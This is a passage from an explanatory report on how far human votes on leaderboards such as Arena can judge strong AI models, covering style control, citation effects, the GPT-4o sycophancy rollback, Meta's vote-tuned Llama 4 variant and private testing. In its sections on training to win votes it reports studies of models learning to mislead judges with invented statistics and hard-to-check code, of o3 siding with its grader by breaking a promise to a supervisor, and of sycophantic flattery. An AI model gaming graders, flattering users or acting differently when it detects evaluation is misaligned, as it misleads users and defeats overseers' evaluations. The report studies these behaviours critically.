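That number is limited evidence, because it comes from so few tasks that two or three unusual results could account for much of the gap. It also reflects one organisation's idea of good work, which others may not share. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, which has many more tasks. Epoch's marks and Arena's votes also measure different things, because people rarely use a chatbot website to plan a research project to a professional institute's standards.

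### The evidence in the voters' favour

Arena's founders had good evidence that their crowd could judge the models of the time, since experts in their early check agreed with the crowd that GPT-4 Turbo was better than Llama-2-13b. But GPT-4 Turbo won 79% of all its battles against Llama-2-13b, so voters could miss many errors and still put the two models in the right order. A crowd that can rank those two models might do no better than chance on Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6, just as most people can tell a beginner pianist from a professional but can't tell which of two professionals is better.

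In a more demanding test, Chen and colleagues found that the stronger model's share of decisive votes held steady in 2024. If voters had become less attentive or less able to tell answers apart, that share would have drifted towards 50%. The trend's standard error of 0.13 percentage points a month rules out a fall of more than about 2 points over the seven and a half months.

The rise in "both are bad" votes also suggests that voters were still reading the answers. The share of these votes rose in all 14 model pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same.

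None of this covers today's models. Voters who can still spot a misread question or code that doesn't run may be unable to choose between two models that rarely make such mistakes. Researchers could repeat the study with pairs of unchanged models from 2026. If the trend stayed flat for the old pairs while votes on the new pairs split almost evenly, that would show that the models had changed rather than the voters.

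### Why might voters split evenly?

Users comparing web pages still separate strong models clearly, and so do Epoch's researchers when they mark tasks from their own work. Some people conclude from the close scores that humans can no longer judge strong models, but that claim is too broad. It is more plausible that casual voters often can't see the difference between two good text answers, though three other explanations would lead to the same scores.

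The prompts may be too easy. Two models of very different ability may both write an excellent packing list, leaving the voter no difference in quality to detect. Arena Expert fits this explanation, as does the old finding that GPT-4 beat a weaker model far more often at writing Python games than at recommending films. Prompts on technical subjects can also be easy. Software and IT questions account for 3.1 million votes on Arena, a third of the text total, and the top two models in that category are one point apart. Many of those questions are presumably routine.

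Or the answers may differ in ways that don't matter to the user. She may see that one packing list is more thorough, but either would be enough for her weekend trip. However, users' standards rise as models improve, which counts against this explanation. Chen and colleagues estimate that the average model on Arena in August 2024 would have won 78% of battles against the average model of May 2023. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. Arena could check its own records to see whether voters have remained as hard to satisfy in the two years since.

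Tone could also hide a real difference in quality. A model's score may barely change if it gains votes for more accurate answers but loses as many for sounding stiff. ChatGPT-4o's high placing relative to GPT-5 looks like an example, since many users were fond of the older model's tone. Opus 4.8, built for long technical tasks, may be another. Style control doesn't correct for tone.

Finally, voters may care about a difference but be unable to detect it. For example, one model might give the right dose of a medicine and another the wrong dose, while both sound equally confident. This explanation matters most for oversight, because it means quality has changed without anyone noticing.

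The scores cannot separate these cases, as a small calculation shows. Fable 5.2 beats Kimi K3 in 72% of front-end battles and 52% of text battles. Suppose that its advantage in text is just as large on a share s of prompts, and that voters split evenly on the rest. Then

0.5 + 0.22 × s = 0.52

and s is about 9%. On the other 91% of prompts, the two answers might be equally good, or Fable 5.2's might be much better in ways that nobody saw. The leaderboard would look the same.

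### What would settle it?

The most informative experiment would repeat the founders' expert check on two closely matched models, because the result would differ under each explanation. Arena would take a random sample of recent battles between, say, Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6, and specialists in each subject would re-judge them with enough time to check the facts.

| Explanation | What the experts would find | A further test |
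|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | Little difference in quality | The same voters separate the models on harder prompts |
| Good enough answers | A difference that doesn't affect the user's purpose | Voters can name the better answer but say they would accept either |
| Tone | A better answer that the crowd often voted against | The votes change after an editor gives both answers the same tone |
| Undetected errors | A better answer that the crowd chose about half the time | The votes change after someone points out the errors |

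Several of these explanations may be true at once, in proportions that vary by subject, so the sample would have to be large enough to break down by type of prompt. Detecting a 60% preference among experts takes about 263 decisive judgments. At half an hour each, comparing one pair of models in one subject would take around 130 hours of work. A company of Arena's size could afford that, but the process is far too slow for ranking 427 models every week.

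Half an hour may also be too little time. The experts of 2024 needed three to five minutes to check an answer, but Epoch's graders were marking work that would take a person much longer to produce. If specialists with ample time still split evenly between two models, the models may be equally good on those prompts, or the specialists may also be unable to detect the differences. Only questions with known answers or consequences that can be observed later could show which is true.

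## What wins votes when correctness is hard to see?

Voters who can't check an answer tend to prefer longer answers, a warmer tone and more citations. On Search Arena, which is open to the public, answers with more citations won more often even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. On SciArena, where researchers vote in the same way, answers with unsupported citations tended to lose. The researchers' expertise may explain the difference, but the platforms also differ in the questions asked and how models find their sources.

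### Experiments from 2023

Researchers knew early on that raters could mistake style for ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained smaller open models to copy ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on targeted tests of skills such as coding and factual recall, these models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not most of its knowledge.

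In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how confident wording affects people's ability to spot errors. They had models write more or less assertively, asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, and compared the results with more careful expert annotations. The crowd workers missed more errors in the assertive answers. A leaderboard therefore can't correct for confident wording just by asking voters to rate accuracy separately, because the wording affects that rating too.

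### Style control, step by step

Arena's team faced a similar puzzle in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked close to the best models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined GPT-4o-mini's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to its many lists and line breaks, and to Claude's tendency to refuse requests. That August the research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, introduced an adjustment called style control, described in its post *Does style matter?* (2024).

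For each battle, a program measures the length of both answers and counts their headers, lists and bold passages. It then calculates the relative difference for each feature:

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

Length is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.33 if the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if they have 520 and 500. The program rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical difference between two answers.

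These differences then go into the Bradley–Terry formula as extra terms:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + g₁ × length difference + g₂ × header difference + g₃ × list difference + g₄ × bold difference

A computer finds the model strengths and the four feature weights, or coefficients, that together best fit the votes. Each coefficient measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning when the two models are equally strong and their answers match on the other features. The adjusted leaderboard ranks models by strength alone, as if they all wrote answers of the same length and format.

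Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of battles, equivalent to a lead of about 43 Arena points. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

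Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of battles, with answers that are always one standard deviation longer. A's log-odds of winning are 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, which leaves 0.156, or a 54% win rate. Style control would cut A's rating lead from 70 points to 27.

The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. A version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tie for first.

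### Adding tone

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to tone and emojis. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five categories, from very negative to very positive. The regression then included these categories and the number of emojis alongside length and formatting.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles. This raw win rate probably overstates how much voters like cheerfulness, since cheerful answers may also be longer or come from stronger models. In the full regression, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect, with a coefficient of −0.004.

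Voters don't always want a friendly answer. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who asked the chatbot to roast them.

Adjusting for tone as well as style lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customised to appeal to voters, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025). Claude 3.7, which wrote more soberly, moved up.

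### Two platforms with the same kind of vote

Search Arena was a section of Arena where people compared models that search the web before answering. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from the section's first seven weeks. Users asked for a simple fact in only about a fifth of the prompts. In most, they asked for something broader, such as a recommendation, an analysis or a summary of several sources.

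*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same format for questions about scientific literature, such as how to characterise large RNA molecules for use in medicine. The team recruited 102 researchers for the first phase, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. For each question, the platform gives both models the same 30 passages retrieved from papers. It also removes formatting such as bold text and bullet points, so that voters compare plain prose.

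Both teams used LMSYS's regression to estimate how citations and length relate to votes. They also had AI models check whether each cited source supported the claim attached to it. Miroyan and colleagues did this for about 800 conversations and sorted the citations into supporting, irrelevant and contradicting. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues grouped irrelevant and contradicting citations together.

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
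|---|---|---|
| Voters | Public, 136 countries | Researchers |
| Sources | Each model searches the web | Same 30 passages for both models |
| Coefficient for length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting) |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant |

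On Search Arena, an answer with one standard deviation more supporting citations than an equally strong rival would win about 57% of the time, and so would an answer with the same increase in irrelevant citations. On SciArena, extra supporting citations raise the win rate to 54%, and extra irrelevant or contradicting ones lower it to 46%.

Some of the irrelevant citations on Search Arena led to pages on a related topic, and some to pages that said something slightly different from the answer. A voter would have to open the page and compare it with the claim to notice the problem, but she can see at a glance that an answer has nine citations rather than four.

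### Does expertise explain the difference?

The researchers on SciArena probably noticed more bad citations, because they know their field's literature and may recognise when a cited paper couldn't support the claim. But several other differences between the platforms could produce a similar pattern.

Search Arena and SciArena also differ in the kinds of questions they get, and Search Arena's public voters reward length less on some kinds than on others. On its factual questions, the coefficient for length was only 0.156, less than half its value across all prompts and close to SciArena's 0.141. SciArena's questions usually call for long explanations rather than quick facts, so question type may not explain its low coefficient, but the comparison can't separate the effect of question type from that of the voters' expertise.

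On Search Arena, a model that searches more broadly may find more useful information as well as more pages to cite, so voters could prefer its answer for its content even if some of its citations are irrelevant. On SciArena, both models work from the same passages, so a large number of citations is weaker evidence that a model found more information.

Finally, the negative coefficient on SciArena might come mostly from citations that contradict the answer. If researchers voted strongly against such answers and ignored irrelevant citations, the category that combines both kinds would still show a penalty. The coefficients are also measured in standard deviations, and one standard deviation may be a different number of citations on each platform.

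Both teams checked the quality of their votes. On Search Arena, experts agreed with the original user on 68% of a sample of 100 votes, excluding ties. On SciArena, a second researcher from a similar field agreed with the first in 82% of 400 cases. Some of the disagreement on Search Arena may reflect what the user wanted rather than a mistake, since only the user knew why they had asked.

A direct test would be to show SciArena's answer pairs to members of the public. If they rewarded irrelevant citations, the expertise of SciArena's voters would probably explain the difference.

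### What a closer look at citations found

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena votes with a more detailed regression. The regression separated the number of citations from their diversity. An answer that cites ten papers once each has more diverse citations than one that cites the same paper ten times. The regression also included how much of an answer's content was missing from the rival answer, and let the effects vary between pairs of models and kinds of question.

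Researchers preferred answers with fewer, more diverse citations. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues had found that the number of citations had a small positive effect, so whether more citations help or hurt depends on what else is in the regression.

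Length also no longer had a significant effect, but content that the other answer lacked raised the chance of winning by 4.2 points. The earlier preference for long answers may therefore have been partly a preference for answers that gave the researcher more information.

Hou and colleagues ran a similar analysis on ResearchQA, where 31 annotators with PhD-level training had compared answers to scientific questions. Citations that didn't match the reference list lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. A missing reference is easy to see, so the penalty fits the idea that voters punish the errors they notice. Length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points, in contrast to the SciArena result. But the analysis covered only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models, and the regression had no separate term for each model's strength. If the better model also wrote longer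 answers, some of its advantage would appear as an effect of length.

Neither analysis by Hou and colleagues measured whether the cited papers supported the claims, so neither confirms SciArena's most encouraging finding, that researchers prefer correct attribution. Like the other regressions, they show only which features correlate with votes, not whether changing a feature would change a vote.

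### What style control leaves in and takes out

Style control can adjust only for features that someone has measured. Until 2025, a cheerful tone counted towards a model's strength because the regression had no term for it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Assertive wording, flattery and irrelevant citations would each have to be measured separately. Even then, developers can always find another feature that voters like.

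A single coefficient can also correct too much on some questions and too little on others. Search Arena's public voters, for example, favoured length much less on factual questions than on the rest. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects in search than in ordinary chat. It switched the search leaderboard back to scores without style control while it studied the difference.

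The adjustment may also remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it longer but can also make it more likely to be correct. Even if voters prefer such answers because they are better, the regression may attribute part of that preference to length, and a model that explains its reasoning would then lose points for doing so.

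Tone raises the same difficulty. LMArena's example of a "very negative" answer was a reply to the question of when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot correctly said that this had never happened and called the question nonsense. An adjustment that offsets voters' dislike of negative answers could help a model that corrects its users, but it would penalise helpfulness if positive answers tend to be more helpful.

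A randomised experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would show some voters an original answer and others the same answer with extra headings, a warmer tone or padding. Because the substance would be identical, any difference in votes would come from style. In 2024, LMSYS announced plans for such trials. Even a perfect adjustment for style would leave voters' factual mistakes in the scores. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists a separate factuality ranking that addresses those mistakes.

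### When the problem is what the answer agrees with

Some differences between answers are hard to see even when people look for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to Reddit posts about something upsetting. They asked GPT-5.6 to respond to about 3,000 posts in its default style, as a close friend, and as a therapist.

The friend and therapist versions were both more comforting than the default, but the friend was more likely to endorse the writer's view of what had happened, and the therapist was more likely to suggest another way of looking at it. If someone writes that her sister ignored her messages out of spite, for example, a comforting reply acknowledges that this hurts, while an endorsing reply agrees that the sister was spiteful, even though the chatbot has heard only one side.

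Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to rate replies to 30 of the posts. Each participant read one post with its three replies and used a simplified version of the researchers' checklist to look for specific behaviours. Agreement between individual raters was poor: on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), it was 0.29 for comfort, 0.27 for offering another perspective and 0.08 for endorsement. The endorsement score is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

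Each reply had about three ratings. By majority vote, lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement (60%) that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0-to-4 scale. A leaderboard based on helpfulness would show the two versions as nearly tied.

Trained raters also found endorsement difficult to judge. Their chance-corrected agreement on it was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comfort. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on endorsement, but combining their ratings helped. Their average score had an agreement of 0.41 with the trained raters' average, so the lay ratings contained some signal.

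Endorsement isn't always a flaw, since the writer may have been treated badly. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off. Their participants were also judging replies to strangers, and people reading replies about their own problems might find endorsement even harder to notice, or might like it more.

### How many Arena votes are wrong?

Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, formatting and confidence over accuracy. In one of its two examples, a voter chose an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has almost twice the area, which the voter could have worked out with a calculator.

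The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge describes almost none of its method. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew how the user had voted, or how it treated ties. If every vote had picked a winner and the reviewers had to do the same, random voting would produce about 50% disagreement, and Surge's result would mean that Arena voters do no better than a coin toss. If the reviewers could also choose "tie" or "both are bad", there would be more ways to disagree, and 52% would be weaker evidence against the voters.

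Surge also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells human evaluation to AI companies, and Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes it as one of Arena's peers. Surge overstates its criticism when it says Arena has no quality control. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Surge also says emojis are an easy way to gain votes, but LMArena found almost no effect from them in its regression.

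Other checks reflect better on voters. The 68% agreement between experts and users on Search Arena is well above chance, although it comes from only 100 votes. On SciArena, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 133 votes from the wider research community and judged 9% of them wrong and another 17% debatable. They were checking their own platform and had an interest in a good result, just as Surge had in a bad one. Neither the researchers who vote on SciArena nor Search Arena's users are typical of Arena's text voters, so the share of wrong votes on the main leaderboard remains unknown.

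## What happens when models are trained to win votes?

Training a model to win votes reinforces whatever voters reward, including mistakes they don't notice. The model should mostly improve when voters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but otherwise it may learn to write wrong answers that look right, which would still raise its score.

### Why training makes a weak judge worse

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate many answers, and a second AI system, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the raters missed a certain kind of error, the reward model will probably miss it too.

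Suppose a judge approves 90% of a chatbot's correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones (the numbers are invented). On questions the chatbot can answer, it is most likely to win approval by being right. On questions it can't answer, it wins approval only when the judge fails to catch a wrong answer. Training makes the wrong answers she misses more common, so she may end up approving 60% of wrong answers rather than 20%, even though she is as careful as before. Similarly, the expert check that Arena's founders ran in 2024 can't show that votes are reliable for models that developers have since trained to win them.

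### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with human judges on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the chatbot chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, a programming test, it wrote code to solve a problem.

The QuALITY experiments used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY questions. In the APPS experiments, the chatbot earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check code with a few simple tests.

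The team then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer using the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. The team paid them more for correct judgments. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training.

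| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | False positive rate | All judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| APPS, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more answers after training, but the chatbots' accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 on APPS, which the paper's summary writes as percentages. In relative terms, people accepted about 60% more of the wrong answers. The 24.1-point rise came from training on task-specific ratings, while training on a reward based on Arena votes produced a 23.5-point rise.

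Training made the chatbot's errors harder to find, even though the judges spent at least as much time looking. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. Before training, the chatbot sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards it argued consistently and backed its claims with invented statistics that people found convincing. Its programs became more tangled, so the programmers relied on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the earlier model's, yet the programmer's own tests found errors only in the earlier model's program.

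When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

### A dispute over the training setup

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-ran part of the experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). During training, the software cut each QuALITY passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information for the chatbot to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it had no way to recognise the right answer.

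Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward based on Arena votes, but gave both systems the full passage. They also switched to a newer chatbot, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49%, roughly chance, to 72%. When they cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The new chatbot or the step-by-step reasoning therefore also made a difference.

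The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that truncation is common in popular training software, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't overturn the results with human judges, which Chandna and colleagues didn't try to repeat. They retrained the chatbot in only one of the three setups. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a less severe flaw.

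The corrected experiment is fairly encouraging for leaderboards because it shows that a reward learned from Arena votes can make a model more accurate when the relevant facts are available. The original setup resembles a harder case, in which the judge can't check the answer and the model lacks the information to get it right. Today's chatbots receive the whole prompt and can often answer correctly, so the danger is greatest on questions too hard for both the model and the voter.

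### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can learn habits that please its judge without learning who the judge is. It may also learn to work out what the judge wants and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests OpenAI's reasoning model o3 for this second behavior. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

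The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They didn't put these preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

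| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also grew during training across 14 coding tests, though the trend was stronger on some.

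The study's graders were computer programs, not leaderboard voters. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may behave this way in tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary chat. If the tendency carries over, a model that recognised an Arena battle could adapt its answers to voters and behave differently elsewhere. Its score would then be a poor guide to how it treats other users.

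### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, user approval skewed an update to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It said that several changes may have contributed to the sycophancy, though each had looked helpful by itself.

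Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If users like being flattered, training on their ratings will make a model flatter them, and the model will then do well in a trial that measures what they like.

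In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This distinction also matters for Arena, whose voters usually judge a single short conversation. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

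User feedback also helped OpenAI spot the problem within days. Flattery is easy to recognise when it recurs across many conversations, but users might take longer to notice that a model had learned to hide factual errors.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Three weeks before the GPT-4o update, Meta had used Arena to promote its new model, Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the model's value for money and reported an LMArena score of 1417, which ranked second. The score was for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

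LMArena responded, in a statement Willison quotes, that Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy wasn't what LMArena expected from developers. It released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the public version to the site. Meta told The Verge that the experimental version was chat-optimised and one of many it experiments with, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

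*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the customised model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons in its battles. When the leaderboard controlled for style, the model fell from second to fifth. The public version ranked 32nd on 12 April, although many score differences between models were small.

The public version was a fairly strong model for its time, ranking 15th of 101 models on Epoch AI's capability index at release, according to the group's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The large gap between the two versions on Arena therefore probably reflects how Meta tuned the experimental one for voters. Some of that tuning may have made the answers more useful, but the votes don't show how much of it was superficial. To find out, someone would have to give both versions the same tests with answer keys.

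Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

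### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. They drew on 2 million battles and argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. LMArena disputed several of their claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

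| Singh and colleagues' claim | LMArena's reply |
|---|---|
| A few favoured companies could test many private variants and publish only the best score. | Any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and the policy has been public since March 2024. |
| In a simulation, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. The real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades. |
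| Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. | The confidence intervals overlap, so this is ordinary noise. |
| Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, and fully open-source models 8.9%. | Open models account for 40.9% if the count includes open-weight models such as Llama. |
| Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on ArenaHard. | ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts that an AI model grades, so the result doesn't apply to Arena. |

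Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and LMArena was defending its product.

The disagreement over open models is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, separately from fully open-source ones. Their figures for the two groups total 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%. The similar totals don't resolve the complaint about unequal access, because dozens of developers share that portion. Singh and colleagues also found that developers who connect their own models to Arena can collect every prompt those models receive, while a developer whose model runs on another company's servers may have to request a 20% sample.

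Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data to see whether it helps. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of ArenaHard comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. The copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively. Arena data therefore made the model better at Arena-style prompts without adding to its general knowledge. Some of that gain may be worthwhile, since training on real requests can teach a model to answer them well. Training on Arena data also helps because some prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared word for word the following month.

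LMArena is right that an AI grader's verdicts aren't votes, but Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. It is reasonable to expect some of the improvement to appear in live votes, though the experiment can't show how much.

### What choosing the best of N variants adds

LMArena's 11 points and Singh and colleagues' 100 points largely measure different things, as a short calculation shows.

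Suppose a company enters N equally good variants and publishes the one with the highest score. Each measured score differs from the true one by a random error. The winner will usually be a variant that got lucky, and on average its score is too high by

bonus = c × standard error of one score

where c is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If a model faces evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347 / √(number of votes) Arena points, or 7.8 points after 2,000 votes.

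| Variants tested (N) | c | Average bonus after 2,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 points |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. Such a bonus matters at the top of the table, where the ten best models of early September 2026 were within 15 points of one another. But it shrinks as new votes come in. If the winner of 27 variants collects another 2,000 votes, the lucky early votes make up only half of its total, and the bonus falls from 16 points to 8. After another 18,000 votes, it is less than 2. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

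Now suppose the 27 variants are equally accurate but differ in style, which gives their true scores a standard deviation of 20 points. The top variant will score about 43 points above the average. About 6 of those points are luck and will disappear with more votes, but the other 37 will remain because voters prefer its style.

Singh and colleagues' simulation assumed variants whose true scores differed, so the bonus depended mainly on how far apart those scores were. The paper reports a bonus of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that any sizeable boost must come from "substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. This is true if the best model is the one that wins the most votes, but if voters can't tell which variant is more accurate, private testing lets a company select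 for style.

### Is winning a vote like persuading someone?

Recent models are very good at changing people's minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. Elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers.

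The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

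Arena voters face a similar difficulty when they read a long answer full of claims they can't check, and their preference for longer answers fits this pattern. But the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade people on political questions that have no answer key. An Arena model isn't normally told to persuade, and voters see a rival answer that may contradict the model's. Shifting someone's view of a policy by 13 points is also different from convincing them that a misstated tax rule is correct.

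The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. This fading doesn't protect a leaderboard, because people vote within minutes of reading an answer.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes too far in concluding that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model's answers are to typical users, since voters can run code or see that a web page is broken. The paper also relies on Singh and colleagues' findings about private testing and access to data, which don't show that voters believed anything false. Wen and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, but it used small models from 2023, and its judges were paid to find the right answer. The study didn't measure how often ordinary Arena users accept false claims from a current model trained on millions of votes.

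## How well do non-experts judge when they can consult a stronger model?

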